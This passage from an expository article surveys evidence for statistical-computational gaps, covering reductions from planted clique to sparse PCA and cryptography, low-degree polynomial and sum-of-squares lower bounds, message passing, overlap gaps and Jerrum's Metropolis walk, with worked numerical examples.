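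A reduction from planted clique shows that, if finding planted cliques of size up to √M in a graph with M vertices is hard, then no efficient algorithm for sparse PCA can succeed at weaker signals than the best known algorithms, at any sparsity level. The result applies to Gaussian data in which the number of non-zero entries and the signal strength may vary slightly.

Their other result needs a much weaker assumption, that cliques smaller than $M^{\alpha}$ are hard to find for some α below 1/2. With only this assumption, the earlier reductions no longer match the best algorithms at any sparsity, and they show no gap when α is 1/3 or less. Brennan and Bresler's bound stays tight for every k that grows more slowly than $N^{\alpha/3}$. A fast algorithm for cliques of size $M^{0.4}$ would disprove the planted clique conjecture, but the gap in very sparse PCA would remain as long as cliques of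 size $M^{0.1}$ were still hard. Even a mild improvement on the best sparse PCA algorithms in this regime would lead to fast algorithms for cliques smaller than any fixed power of M. These results describe growth rates, and the regime is narrow at realistic sizes. For a million samples, $N^{\alpha/3}$ is only 10 even at α = 1/2.

This makes the evidence for a gap in very sparse PCA stronger than the evidence for the exact threshold in planted clique. The sparse PCA evidence depends only on planted cliques of some polynomial size being hard to find, and no algorithm from the past three decades has come close to disproving that.

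### What reductions reach, and what a small leak adds

Theorists have also reduced planted clique to community detection, to approximating Nash equilibria in games, and to checking whether a table of measurements is suitable for recovering sparse signals. *Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation* (2026) extends this to counting the holes of each dimension in a shape. Its hardness result holds for the distribution of shapes that the reduction produces from planted clique graphs, and the paper does not claim that these resemble the data analysts usually have. An average-case reduction is evidence about one distribution, and the same task may be easy on another.

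For a long time, these reductions mostly reached problems that looked like planted clique, with a small block of raised signal inside a large table of noise. Many suspected gaps involve other structures. In robust estimation, for example, an adversary has corrupted some of the samples. Brennan and Bresler (2020) extend the reductions to other structures by assuming that planted clique stays hard even if a little information about the clique's position leaks out. They call this version of the problem secret leakage planted clique.

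One such leak divides the vertices into K equal groups, each containing exactly one member of the clique. For a million vertices and a clique of 500, each group has 2,000 vertices. Specifying the clique takes about 6,200 bits, and the division into groups reveals about 700 of them. But every vertex still has a one in 2,000 chance of belonging to the clique, so the leak does not show where to start looking. Naming 21 members of the clique would reveal only about 230 bits but would help far more, because those members are enough to find all the others.

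The leak is useful because it guarantees that each group contains exactly one special vertex, although its place is unknown. The reduction can therefore multiply the group's entries by a matrix chosen in advance, with one column for each possible place. Each column contains a version of the pattern that the target problem needs, so the output has the right kind of structure whichever vertex is special.

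In this way Brennan and Bresler obtained tight gaps for robust versions of sparse mean estimation and sparse regression, for mixtures of regressions, for finding a hidden direction in tables with more than two dimensions, and for several forms of community detection. For a number of these problems, this was the first evidence of a gap from a reduction. The results need a stronger assumption, since a problem with a leak could be easier than the original. Brennan and Bresler support the assumption by proving that some standard families of algorithms fail on the problem with the leak. One of their assumptions, which involves groups of several vertices instead of edges, would suffice for all of their results, but no one has derived it from ordinary planted clique. Maleki and colleagues list a closely related open problem, whether the hypergraph and standard forms of planted clique are equivalent.

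All these results assume that planted clique, or a variant of it, is hard, so they aren't independent evidence. If planted clique turned out to be easy at every polynomial size, most of them would lose their support at once.

### Starting from the worst case of lattice problems

Reductions can also start from lattice problems. A lattice is the grid of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors, and a basic task is to find a short non-zero point of the grid given only those vectors. This is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the best known algorithms for finding a nearly shortest point take exponential time.

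In 2005 Oded Regev connected lattices to learning with errors, a problem about typical inputs. The solver sees many linear equations in unknown whole numbers, modulo some number q, with a small random error added to each right-hand side. Eliminating the unknowns one at a time would solve the equations if they were exact, but here each step adds errors together until they hide the answer. The data still determine the answer, so this is another statistical–computational gap. With enough equations, only one list of unknowns nearly fits them all, and an exhaustive search would find it.

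Regev's reduction shows that an efficient algorithm for typical instances of learning with errors would solve certain lattice problems in the worst case. Learning with errors is therefore hard if those problems are hard for some lattices, whereas the hardness of planted clique has to be assumed for typical random graphs. Learning parity with noise, a close relative with equations modulo 2, has no such worst-case reduction. According to *Spectral Method attacks Sparse LWE, Sparse LPN and Beyond* (2026), confidence in its hardness comes from decades of attempts to break it.

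*Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (2024) reduces lattice problems to sparse linear regression, the task of predicting an outcome from a few of many measured quantities. Lattice problems require whole-number solutions and regression does not, so the reduction adds to the table of measurements a specially designed block that turns the whole-number condition into a sparsity condition. Combined with Regev's work, this yields a distribution over regression problems that is hard on average if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. The authors believe it is the first such result for sparse regression. The special block makes the measurements unlike those of an ordinary study, a limitation this result shares with the Betti number result.

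### Why P ≠ NP is not enough

A reduction would be most convincing if it started from the assumption that P and NP differ. Sparse PCA is NP-hard in the worst case, and *On the Worst-Case Approximability of Sparse PCA* (Chan, Papailiopoulos and Rubinstein, 2015) shows that even finding a direction within a factor slightly below 1 of the best is NP-hard. Neither result covers typical data, which can be much easier. Berthet and Rigollet give the example of cutting a graph into two equal halves with as few edges as possible between them, which is hard in the worst case but can be easy on average.

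Deriving the hardness of planted clique from P ≠ NP would require a reduction that turns any logic formula into what looks like a typical random graph while keeping the answer recoverable. The regular structure of lattices makes it possible to turn lattice problems into random-looking ones in this way, but the lattice problems in Regev's result ask only for approximate answers, and nobody has shown that they are NP-hard. For NP-complete problems, theorists have proved that a broad class of such reductions cannot exist unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes built on top of NP, collapses to a low level. Most theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely.

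A further obstacle specific to planted clique is that it can be at most quasi-polynomially hard. Knowing a logarithmic number of the clique's vertices is enough to find the rest. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The planted tensor problem over finite fields* that searching all sets of 3 log₂ n vertices therefore finds the clique in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, however large it is.

If a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to planted clique existed, the quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for planted clique would solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in quasi-polynomial time. OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in October 2026 that the exponential time hypothesis fails, but a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would be far more surprising. The hypothesis could fail even if 3-SAT required time such as $2^{n/\log n}$, which is still far slower than quasi-polynomial.

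Planted clique can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, so a polynomial-time reduction from it can show that a problem such as sparse PCA takes more than polynomial time, but not that it takes more than quasi-polynomial time. The best known algorithms for sparse PCA are slower than that in much of the hard region. This is one reason Brennan and Bresler's 2019 reduction also starts from planted dense subgraph, where the hidden group is denser than its surroundings but not necessarily fully connected. Starting there gives the same thresholds, and the hardness results also apply to slower algorithms.

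### Building encryption on planted clique

Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical inputs, and they have used planted clique for several purposes. They also need an eavesdropper to do barely better than guessing, which the planted clique conjecture does not directly imply. The version used in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (Nagda and Raghavendra, 2025) does not rule out a fast test that is right about 56% of the time when graphs with and without a clique are equally common.

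Reductions from planted clique to itself close most of that distance. Building on work by Shuichi Hirahara and Nobutaka Shimizu, Nagda and Raghavendra prove that, if the conjecture holds, no fast test beats counting all the edges by more than a vanishing fraction. In a graph with a million vertices and a planted clique of 100, edge counting is right about 50.14% of the time. They also give another way to plant a clique, for which any fast test's advantage over guessing falls below any chosen power of 1/n.

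Public-key encryption is a harder goal. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it, so the hard problem must contain a trapdoor that makes it easy for the key holder to solve. Almost all known schemes take their trapdoor from number theory, algebra, codes or lattices. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, build one in which the planted clique is the trapdoor. Their scheme also relies on noisy linear equations modulo a prime, where each equation involves only a few unknowns and a small fraction of the right-hand sides are random. They assume that no fast algorithm can tell these right-hand sides from completely random ones, provided that every small set of equations involves many different unknowns.

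In outline, the key holder generates a graph with a planted clique, derives a system of equations from it and publishes the equations. To send a 0, the sender picks random values for the unknowns, computes the right-hand sides and corrupts a few of them. To send a 1, the sender picks all the right-hand sides at random. The equations from the clique share so many unknowns that a small set of them has more equations than unknowns, so some weighted sum of that set cancels every unknown. The key holder computes the same weighted sum of the right-hand sides. The result is zero for a 0, unless a right-hand side in that set was corrupted, and almost never zero for a 1.

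An eavesdropper does not know where the clique is. By the planted clique conjecture, she cannot tell the published equations from equations that come from a graph without a clique. Without a clique, no small set of equations overlaps enough to cancel the unknowns, and the second assumption implies that she cannot tell the two kinds of message apart.

An ordinary random graph already contains accidental cliques of about 2 log₂ n vertices, which would create heavy overlaps without any planting. Ghosal and colleagues therefore first build a sparser graph. Each new vertex stands for a group of ℓ old ones, where ℓ is a small power of log n, and two new vertices share an edge only if their groups together form a clique. They keep only a small random fraction of the new vertices. Edges become rare except inside the planted clique, where every pair of vertices still shares one. The new graph has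 slightly more than polynomially many vertices, so the reduction must assume that, for some α above 0, no algorithm solves planted clique in time $n^{(\log n)^{\alpha}}$. An α of 0.001 would be enough, which gives a running time far below the quasi-polynomial time in which planted clique can be solved.

Neither assumption, at the scheme's parameters, was known to give public-key encryption on its own, and building a scheme from planted clique alone remains an open problem. Resembling planted clique also does not guarantee that a scheme is secure. Ghosal and colleagues mention an earlier proposal, inspired by cliques in a modified random graph, that other researchers broke with a polynomial-time attack.

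Such schemes need large graphs because planted clique can be solved in quasi-polynomial time. If the best attack took exactly $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, a graph would need about 2,500 vertices, or 0.4 megabytes, to force an attacker to take 2¹²⁸ steps. Forcing 2²⁵⁶ steps would take 65,536 vertices and about 270 megabytes. Liu and colleagues propose replacing graphs with tensors, tables of numbers with three dimensions, and hiding a subspace on which the tensor vanishes. They conjecture that finding the subspace takes exponential time, which would allow much smaller public data. They support the conjecture with an analysis of several algorithms and some computer experiments, but it has been tested much less than the hardness of planted clique.

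## Proofs that whole families of algorithms fail

Reductions show that sparse PCA is hard if planted clique is, but nobody can prove that planted clique is hard. Theorists can, however, prove without assuming anything that particular kinds of algorithm fail, and they call these results unconditional lower bounds. Each one covers every algorithm of its kind, including those nobody has written down. Its value as evidence that a problem is hard depends on how much of what fast algorithms can do is also possible with algorithms of that kind.

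### Polynomials as algorithms

Many methods of finding a clique amount to computing a polynomial in the data. With +1 for each edge and −1 for each missing edge, as before, the sum of all the entries is a polynomial of degree 1 that measures the number of edges. Multiplying the three entries around each triangle and adding up the products gives a polynomial of degree 3. In general, a polynomial of degree D is a weighted sum over patterns of at most D edges, where the value of a pattern is the product of the entries on its edges.

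A polynomial is a good detector if planting a clique shifts its average by much more than its random variation, both with and without the clique. Wein calls this strong separation. A threshold halfway between the two averages then gives a test whose error probability goes to zero. The low-degree advantage measures how close polynomials of degree at most D can come to this:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}=\max_{f}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{planted}}[f]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}[f^2]}}.$$

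The advantage is at least 1, because a constant polynomial scores 1. If it stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D strongly separates the two cases. If it tends to 1, none separates them even weakly (by an amount comparable to the random variation). The formula leaves out the variation of f when a clique is present, which can only make the advantage look larger.

The maximum has an explicit formula because the patterns are uncorrelated in a purely random graph. Each pattern averages 0 there, and its square is always 1. The product of two different patterns is another pattern, because the edges they share cancel, so it also averages 0. The best polynomial therefore weights each pattern by its average in the planted case, and the squared advantage is the sum of the squares of those averages.

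### The calculation for planted clique

Take a pattern whose edges touch v vertices. If any of these vertices lies outside the clique, at least one of the pattern's entries is a fair coin flip, and the product averages 0. If all v vertices lie in the clique, every entry is +1 and so is the product. The pattern's planted average is therefore the probability that the clique contains all v vertices, which is about $(k/n)^v$, and it adds $(k/n)^{2v}$ to the squared advantage. A given shape with v vertices fits into the graph in about $n^v$ places, or somewhat fewer if it is symmetric, so together its copies add about

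$$n^v\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2v}=\left(\frac{k^2}{n}\right)^{v}.$$

If k² is well below n, larger shapes add less and less. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, the ratio k²/n is 0.01. Single edges together add 0.00005, and shapes on three vertices together add less than a millionth. For k = 3,000 the ratio is 9, and single edges alone add about 40, which is the square of 6.4, the number of standard deviations by which such a clique raises the edge count.

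The formula does not depend on the number of edges in a pattern, because once v vertices are in the clique, every pair of them is joined. But there are $2^{v(v-1)/2}$ ways to draw edges among v vertices, and as v grows this number eventually outweighs any shrinking factor $(k^2/n)^v$. With a million vertices and k = 100, the total reaches 1 when patterns may have up to roughly 80 edges, mostly spread over about 25 vertices. The limit on the degree excludes such patterns.

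Mao proves in his tutorial that, for k up to $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, the advantage tends to 1 at every degree that grows more slowly than (log n/log log n)². Wein says this is close to the best possible. Exhaustive search looks for a clique with a few times log n vertices, which has on the order of log² n edges, so a polynomial of about that degree should find the clique.

Similar results hold for recovery, where a polynomial estimates a quantity that is 1 if a given vertex belongs to the clique and 0 if it doesn't. Answering k/n for every vertex gives a mean squared error of about k/n. When k is below the $n^{1/2}$ threshold, no polynomial of roughly this degree improves on that by more than a vanishing fraction. When k exceeds $n^{1/2}$ by a factor of $n^{\varepsilon}$ for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, polynomials of constant degree can make the error smaller than any chosen power of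 1/n.

### Why logarithmic degree stands for polynomial time

A polynomial of fixed degree has only polynomially many terms, so a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time. Conversely, Wein presents the hypothesis that, for natural statistical problems, polynomials of degree about log n do at least as well as every polynomial-time algorithm. The main reason for this hypothesis is that the best known algorithms are such polynomials.

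The eigenvector method shows where the logarithm comes from. Each round of scoring multiplies the scores by the matrix once, so after t rounds every score is a polynomial of degree t in the entries. Suppose that, after rescaling, a planted structure produces one eigenvalue of 1 + ε while all the others lie between −1 and 1. Raise all n eigenvalues to the power 2t and add them up, which gives a polynomial of degree 2t in the entries. Without the structure the sum is at most n. With it, the sum is at least $(1+\varepsilon)^{2t}$, which exceeds n once

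$$2t>\frac{\ln n}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

For a million vertices this is a degree of about 34 if the eigenvalue stands out by 50%, and about 145 if it stands out by 10%. (Since the advantage for k = 100 already grows at degree 80, a million vertices are too few to separate log n from log² n. The theorems concern growth rates.)

Kunisky and Mao built their recent algorithms from subgraph counts, which are polynomials by definition. A polynomial can also approximate the steep function that message passing applies to the scores, and theorists have proved in several settings that a fixed number of rounds corresponds to a polynomial of fixed degree.

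The hypothesis extends to slower algorithms, with degree D corresponding to a running time of roughly $n^D$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Sparse PCA fits this extended hypothesis. Suppose the million samples of a million measurements have a hidden direction with 10,000 non-zero entries and a signal strength of 0.5. Strong detection then requires a degree of order k²/n, here 100, and the best known algorithms take about $e^{k^2/n}$, or 10⁴³, steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Wein lists dozens of other problems where the required degree is consistent with the best known running time, including community detection and group testing, in which a laboratory tests pooled samples to find a few infected people.

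A polynomial's degree can still be a poor guide to its running time. Most polynomials of degree log n take much longer than polynomial time to evaluate, so ruling them all out is more than is necessary. The more serious problem is that some high-degree polynomials are fast to evaluate. The determinant of an n × n matrix has degree n, yet a computer can find it in about n³ steps. The hypothesis is that such polynomials don't help with natural statistical problems. Songtao Mao (2026) disproved its most precise general version, the low-degree conjecture, in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*.

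*Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) explains that a small advantage rules out polynomials that stay concentrated on noise and have a large average on planted data. But a polynomial could have similar averages on noise and planted data and still be distributed differently, so that some threshold tells the two apart. Wein describes ruling out such thresholds as an important open problem, although he knows of no natural problem where allowing them changes the answer.

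A large advantage can also be misleading, because a rare event in the planted data may dominate the average. In a planted dense subgraph, for example, the hidden group may occasionally contain an unusually dense cluster. Theorists then repeat the calculation on planted data that excludes the rare event.

Nagda and Raghavendra also linked polynomials to all fast algorithms for planted clique. They derived their bound on fast tests by proving that, if the planted clique conjecture holds, no polynomial-time test can exceed the advantage of the best polynomial of a large fixed degree by more than a vanishing fraction, at any clique size of the form $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$.

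### Refuting a clique

A refutation algorithm tries to prove that a graph contains no clique of size k. It outputs either "no" or "maybe". It must never output "no" on any graph that has a k-clique, and it must output "no" on nearly all purely random graphs. Detection is easier because a detection test may be wrong on rare graphs.

The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of +1s and −1s illustrates the difference between detecting a planted clique and proving that none exists. A graph with a k-clique always has an eigenvalue of at least k − 1. In a random graph on n = 1,000,000 vertices, the largest eigenvalue is about 2√n, or 2,000, which proves that the graph has no clique much larger than 2,000. Planting a clique of size k = 1,500 typically raises the largest eigenvalue to about k + n/k, or 2,167, so a test for values above 2,000 detects it. But a largest eigenvalue of 2,000 does not rule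 out a 1,500-clique, since such a clique only guarantees an eigenvalue of at least 1,499.

In this example, only the constant in front of √n differs. Like exact recovery, refutation is at least as hard as detection, since one can guess "planted" whenever a refutation algorithm outputs "maybe". Nobody knows a general way to turn refutation into recovery or the reverse. For planted clique, theorists believe that all three tasks become easy at clique sizes around √n, but in other problems the thresholds differ. In one version of graph colouring with q colours, where each vertex has d neighbours, detection becomes easy once d exceeds q², while refutation appears to need d above 4q².

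### Sum-of-squares proofs

The sum-of-squares method searches systematically for a proof that a graph has no k-clique. Each vertex i gets a variable $x_i$ that equals 1 if the vertex is in the clique and 0 otherwise, so a k-clique is a solution to three kinds of equation: $x_i^2=x_i$ for every vertex, $x_ix_j=0$ for every pair without an edge, and $\sum_i x_i=k$. The method tries to derive a contradiction from these equations and the fact that squares are never negative.

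For two vertices without an edge between them, for instance, the equations give

$$0\le(1-x_i-x_j)^2=1-x_i-x_j,$$

so at most one of them is in the clique. The same argument works for any group of vertices with no edges among them. If the whole graph splits into k − 1 such groups, the sum of all the variables is at most k − 1, which contradicts the third equation.

The degree d limits how complicated the polynomials in the proof may be. A computer can search all proofs of degree d in time $n^{O(d)}$ by semidefinite programming, which algorithms for sparse PCA also use. Sum-of-squares proofs are more powerful than several earlier proof systems. Uriel Feige and Robert Krauthgamer had shown that one of those systems needs cliques of size at least $\sqrt{n/2^d}$, but sum-of-squares might have worked with much smaller ones.

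*Sum-of-squares lower bounds for planted clique* (Meka, Potechin and Wigderson, 2015) proved the first limit, but it showed only that degree-$d$ sum-of-squares cannot find cliques up to about $n^{1/d}$ in size. Later improvements still left open the possibility that, for every ε above zero, some high but fixed degree could find cliques of size $n^{\varepsilon}$. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) ruled that out.

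One can prove that no refutation of degree d exists by assigning each product of up to d variables a number that serves as its fake average over a collection of k-cliques. No such cliques exist in a random graph, but the numbers only have to satisfy the three kinds of equation and give every square a non-negative average. Numbers that do this rule out a refutation, because a refutation would express −1 as a sum of squares plus multiples of the equations, and taking the fake average of both sides would give −1 on one side and zero or more on the other.

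The numbers are hard to choose. Earlier constructions roughly gave each vertex an average of k/n, set the average to zero for pairs without an edge, and otherwise treated the vertices as nearly independent. Barak and colleagues show that these constructions miss weak dependencies that matter from degree four onwards. For example, if vertex 17 is not in a planted clique, its neighbours are slightly less likely to be in it and its non-neighbours slightly more likely.

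Barak and colleagues instead derive the numbers from planted cliques, a technique they call pseudo-calibration. They require the fake average of every low-degree polynomial in the edges and the variables, when averaged over purely random graphs, to equal the polynomial's true average over graphs with a planted clique. This requirement essentially determines all the numbers. The hard part of the proof is showing that the fake average of every square is then non-negative.

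For some constant c, the sum-of-squares method of degree d fails to refute cliques of size up to

$$n^{\frac12-c\sqrt{d/\log n}}.$$

For a fixed d, the exponent approaches 1/2 slowly as n grows. If c were 1 and d were 4, it would reach 0.4 only when n was around 10¹⁷⁴. Kunisky and Mao point out that the result does not quite cover every size below √n. A clique of √n/log n vertices, for example, is too large for the theorem to cover and grows too slowly for known polynomial-time algorithms to find. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) extends the result to graphs in which several separate cliques might be hidden, but leaves a similar range of sizes uncovered.

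The theorem is strictly about refutation. Barak and colleagues explain that it also implies the failure of the natural detection test, which compares the largest clique size that sum-of-squares cannot exclude. Some recovery methods fail as well, because even a graph with a planted clique has fake averages of the right size that depend only on the random part of the graph, so they carry no information about where the clique is.

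The low-degree method grew out of this proof. The fake average of the constant 1 has to be close to 1, and checking this involves almost the same sum of patterns as the advantage. Sum-of-squares results obtained through pseudo-calibration therefore contain a low-degree bound for detection, so the two methods' agreement about planted clique is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. The sum-of-squares theorem still proves considerably more than the low-degree bound.

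### Predictions from message passing

Statistical physicists study the same gaps through message passing, in which the clique's lead over the outsiders either keeps growing or levels off. They picture the algorithm as a ball rolling downhill on a curve, where the ball's position is the accuracy of the estimate and its height is a quantity called the free energy. In a hard region, the curve has a deep valley at high accuracy and a shallower one at low accuracy, separated by a ridge. The deep valley means that the data determine the answer, but the ball starts on the low-accuracy side of the ridge and settles in the shallower valley. They predict that other fast algorithms get stuck where message passing does.

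Community detection is the task of finding groups in a network whose members are more likely to be linked to one another than to outsiders. In 2011 physicists predicted a sharp threshold for finding the groups, and low-degree calculations later gave the same one. Just below that threshold, the best known running time jumps from polynomial to nearly exponential. In some problems, message passing also predicts the exact error of the best fast estimate. For estimating a hidden direction in a noisy matrix, theorists have proved that no polynomial of constant degree has a smaller error.

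For planted clique, the method finds cliques down to size 0.607√n, but for any constant c > 0, a slower polynomial-time algorithm can find cliques of size c√n. Wein says the method falls short because it has no adjustable setting that lets more running time make up for a weaker signal, as the number of seed vertices does in other clique algorithms.

The mistake is larger in tensor PCA, where the task is to find a hidden unit vector x from an n × n × n table whose entries are $s\,x_ix_jx_l$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, exhaustive search needs a signal s of about √n, the best known polynomial-time algorithms need $n^{3/4}$, and message passing from a random start needs n.

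A simplified version of message passing shows why. It starts with a random direction u and, for each i, adds up the entries in slice i of the table, weighted by $u_ju_l$. The overlap between u and x is about 1/√n, so the result is (s/n)·x plus noise of length √n. For n = 10,000 and s = 2,000, the signal has length 0.2 and the noise 100, so the search makes essentially no progress toward x.

The barrier comes from the starting point, and the same method succeeds from a better one. For each i, add up the entries whose first position is i and whose second and third positions are equal. The squares of the entries of x add up to 1, so the resulting vector is 2,000·x plus noise of length 10,000, and its overlap with x is about 0.2 instead of 0.01. If we use this vector as u and ignore the fact that the rounds reuse the same noise, the next two rounds raise the overlap to about 0.6 and then 0.99.

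### Gaps between good solutions

The overlap gap property is another geometric explanation of hardness. It first appeared in problems with nothing planted, where any good solution will do, such as finding a large clique in a purely random graph. In the 1970s Richard Karp noted that a greedy method, which repeatedly adds a vertex adjacent to all those chosen so far, finds cliques of about log₂ n vertices. Each addition rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so on a million vertices the method stops at around 20. The largest cliques in such a graph have a little over 30 vertices, and the ratio between the two sizes approaches 2 as n grows. No known polynomial-time algorithm improves on the greedy method by a constant factor.

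A problem has an overlap gap if any two good solutions are either nearly the same or nearly unrelated. Such a gap can defeat stable algorithms, whose output changes only a little when the connection between one pair of vertices changes. One random graph can be turned into another, independent one by changing one pair at a time to match the second graph. A stable algorithm's outputs on the first and last graphs are nearly unrelated, so at some point its output must overlap moderately with its first output. If no two good solutions along the path overlap moderately, at least one of the algorithm's outputs is not a good solution.

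Low-degree polynomials are stable in this sense, and Wein notes that versions of this argument are the only known way to prove low-degree bounds for such optimisation problems. But an overlap gap does not always indicate hardness. For example, the shortest-path problem has an overlap gap in some random networks, and standard algorithms solve it quickly.

*The Landscape of the Planted Clique Problem* (2019), by David Gamarnik and Ilias Zadik, examines how much the planted clique overlaps with each set of k vertices that has unusually many internal edges. If every such set contains either few or many members of the clique, with nothing in between, a search that swaps one vertex at a time can't get from a set with few to a set with many without passing through sets with fewer internal edges.

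A rough calculation predicts that local search needs cliques of about $n^{2/3}$ vertices in a graph of n. Suppose the clique has k vertices, and the search's current set also has k vertices, z of them in the clique. A clique member outside the set has about z/2 more neighbours in it than an ordinary vertex has on average. The counts for ordinary vertices vary by about √k/2, and the search can pick the vertices with the highest counts. Ignoring logarithms, the search therefore favours clique members only if z exceeds √k. A random set contains about k²/n clique members, which exceeds √k when k is above $n^{2/3}$. For a million vertices, that threshold is 10,000. The eigenvector method can find a clique of 2,000 in a graph of this size. For local search, a random set of 2,000 contains about 4 clique members when it needs about 45, so the search fills its set with vertices that are well connected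 by chance.

Allowing larger sets fixes this. A set of m vertices contains about km/n clique members, which exceeds √m once m is above (n/k)². For a clique of 2,000, this requires a set of 250,000 vertices, which contains about 500 clique members. Since m cannot exceed n, the method works down to k of about √n. Gamarnik and Zadik found the same shift in the overlap gap when they allowed sets much larger than the clique.

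Wein notes that the evidence for the gap below $n^{2/3}$ was partly a calculation of expected numbers, not a full proof. *Densest Subgraphs of a Dense Erdös-Rényi Graph. Asymptotics, Landscape and Universality* (2022) later proved that the planted clique model has an overlap gap.

### Jerrum's random walk

One of the earliest arguments for the √n threshold came from Jerrum's 1992 analysis of a random walk he called the Metropolis process. *On the Cryptanalysis via Approximation of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) describes it as a walk among the cliques of the graph. At each step, the walk picks a random vertex and adds it if it is adjacent to every member of the current clique. If the vertex is already a member, the walk removes it with probability 1/w, for some w above 1. In the long run, the walk visits each clique of s vertices with probability proportional to $w^s$, so it favours large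 cliques.

Jerrum proved that when k is $n^{\alpha}$ with α below 1/2, the walk takes more than polynomial time from at least one starting point to reach even a clique somewhat larger than log₂ n. He did not prove that the walk succeeds above √n, though many researchers assumed it would.

Thirty years later, Chen, Mossel and Zadik showed in *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* (2022) that the walk fails for every α below 1, so it misses even cliques much larger than √n. They also covered the natural case of starting from the empty clique, whereas Jerrum's theorem showed only that some bad starting point exists.

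A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the current clique has s members, j of them planted. About $n/2^s$ outside vertices can join it, and about $k/2^{s-j}$ planted ones, so the ratio of planted to outside candidates is $(k/n)2^j$. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, this ratio starts at 1 in 100, and planted candidates become the majority only after seven planted vertices have joined. But the walk runs out of outside candidates after about 20 additions, few of which will have been planted. In general, the walk needs to add log₂(n/k) planted vertices by luck. If k is $n^{\alpha}$, that number grows with log n, and the chance of reaching it falls faster than any power of 1/n.

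Sorting the vertices by their number of neighbours easily finds the same clique of 10,000, because its members exceed the average by ten standard deviations. The walk does not use this difference because it considers only edges to the current clique. Chen, Mossel and Zadik observe that a process that fails at every size is not evidence for a threshold at √n. According to Kunisky and Mao, a modified version of the walk does find cliques whose size is a constant multiple of √n.

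### Where the methods agree, and what they leave open

The table lists the smallest clique and the weakest tensor PCA signal at which each approach works, ignoring logarithmic factors. The signal figures are growth rates, without constants.

| Approach | Planted clique | Tensor PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2 log₂ n | $n^{1/2}$ |
| Best known polynomial-time algorithms | any constant times √n | $n^{3/4}$ |
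| Low-degree polynomials | about √n | $n^{3/4}$ |
| Sum-of-squares | about √n | $n^{3/4}$ |
| Message passing | 0.607√n | n |
| Local search (sets of k vertices, or gradient descent) | $n^{2/3}$ | n |
| Jerrum's random walk | larger than $n^{\alpha}$ for every α below 1 | not applicable |

Low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares match the best algorithms in both problems, but the approaches that follow one search path do not. In each case a small change fixed the search, whether a larger set, a better starting direction or a modified walk. For tensor PCA, gradient descent also improves if each step averages the gradient over many random positions instead of using just one. A proof that one procedure fails is therefore little reason to think that similar procedures fail. The bounds on polynomials and sum-of-squares proofs are more robust because they cover every pattern or proof up to a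 given size, so they usually still apply after small modifications.

Sum-of-squares bounds can overstate the difficulty of detection, however, because they concern refutation, which is a harder task. Wein mentions a modified version designed for detection. Low-degree polynomials can address detection, recovery, refutation and optimisation separately, which is part of the reason he prefers them for making predictions, though he acknowledges that other researchers regard sum-of-squares bounds as much stronger evidence. Both methods also overlap with bounds for statistical query learners, which receive only approximate averages over the data. Under reasonable conditions, the main techniques for proving low-degree and statistical query bounds are equivalent, so bounds from all three methods are not three independent pieces of evidence that a problem is hard.

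None of these families contains every polynomial-time algorithm. If one did, the theorem about it would prove that P and NP differ. Theorists can analyse polynomials of limited degree because they are simple, but such polynomials cannot do everything a computer program can, such as solving a large system of exact equations by elimination. To refute the planted clique conjecture, an algorithm would need to detect something in the graph that no combination of patterns with far fewer than log² n edges can detect with strong separation. It also could not rely on sum-of-squares refutations of any fixed degree. Known algorithms that meet such requirements in other problems mostly exploit exact algebraic structure, which a random graph with a planted clique does not obviously have.

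## Algorithms that beat the predicted limits

Some problems that low-degree polynomials, sum-of-squares proofs and the other standard methods all classify as hard have fast algorithms. Most of these algorithms rely on algebra. The oldest example is Gaussian elimination, which solves linear equations by removing one unknown at a time.

### Random equations over bits

An algorithm is given m equations in n unknown bits. Each equation gives the parity (even or odd) of the sum of three randomly chosen bits. In the planted case, the bits are fixed in advance and satisfy every equation. In the null case, each parity is a coin flip. The algorithm must tell the two cases apart.

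Suppose there are n = 1,000 unknowns and m = 1,020 equations. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to set the unknowns, and each satisfies all the coin-flip equations with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, so the chance that a solution exists in the null case is at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Gaussian elimination takes about a billion steps to check whether a solution exists, so slightly more than n equations are enough for a fast algorithm.

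Low-degree polynomials need about $n^{3/2}$ equations to tell the planted case from the null case. If we write each right-hand side as +1 for even and −1 for odd and multiply several of them together, the product averages 0 in the null case. It also averages 0 over the possible hidden values in the planted case, unless every unknown appears an even number of times and so cancels. The smallest set of equations that cancels, called an even cover, is a pair with the same three unknowns. Among $m$ equations there are about $m^2/2$ pairs, and there are about $n^3/6$ possible sets of three unknowns, so the expected number of matching pairs is about $3m^2/n^3$. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is 0.003 with 1,020 equations and about 3 with 31,600, which is roughly $n^{3/2}$. Larger even covers don't help much, because $2\ell$ equations that cancel contain at most $3\ell$ different unknowns, and the expected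 number of such sets is proportional to $(m^2/n^3)^{\ell}$.

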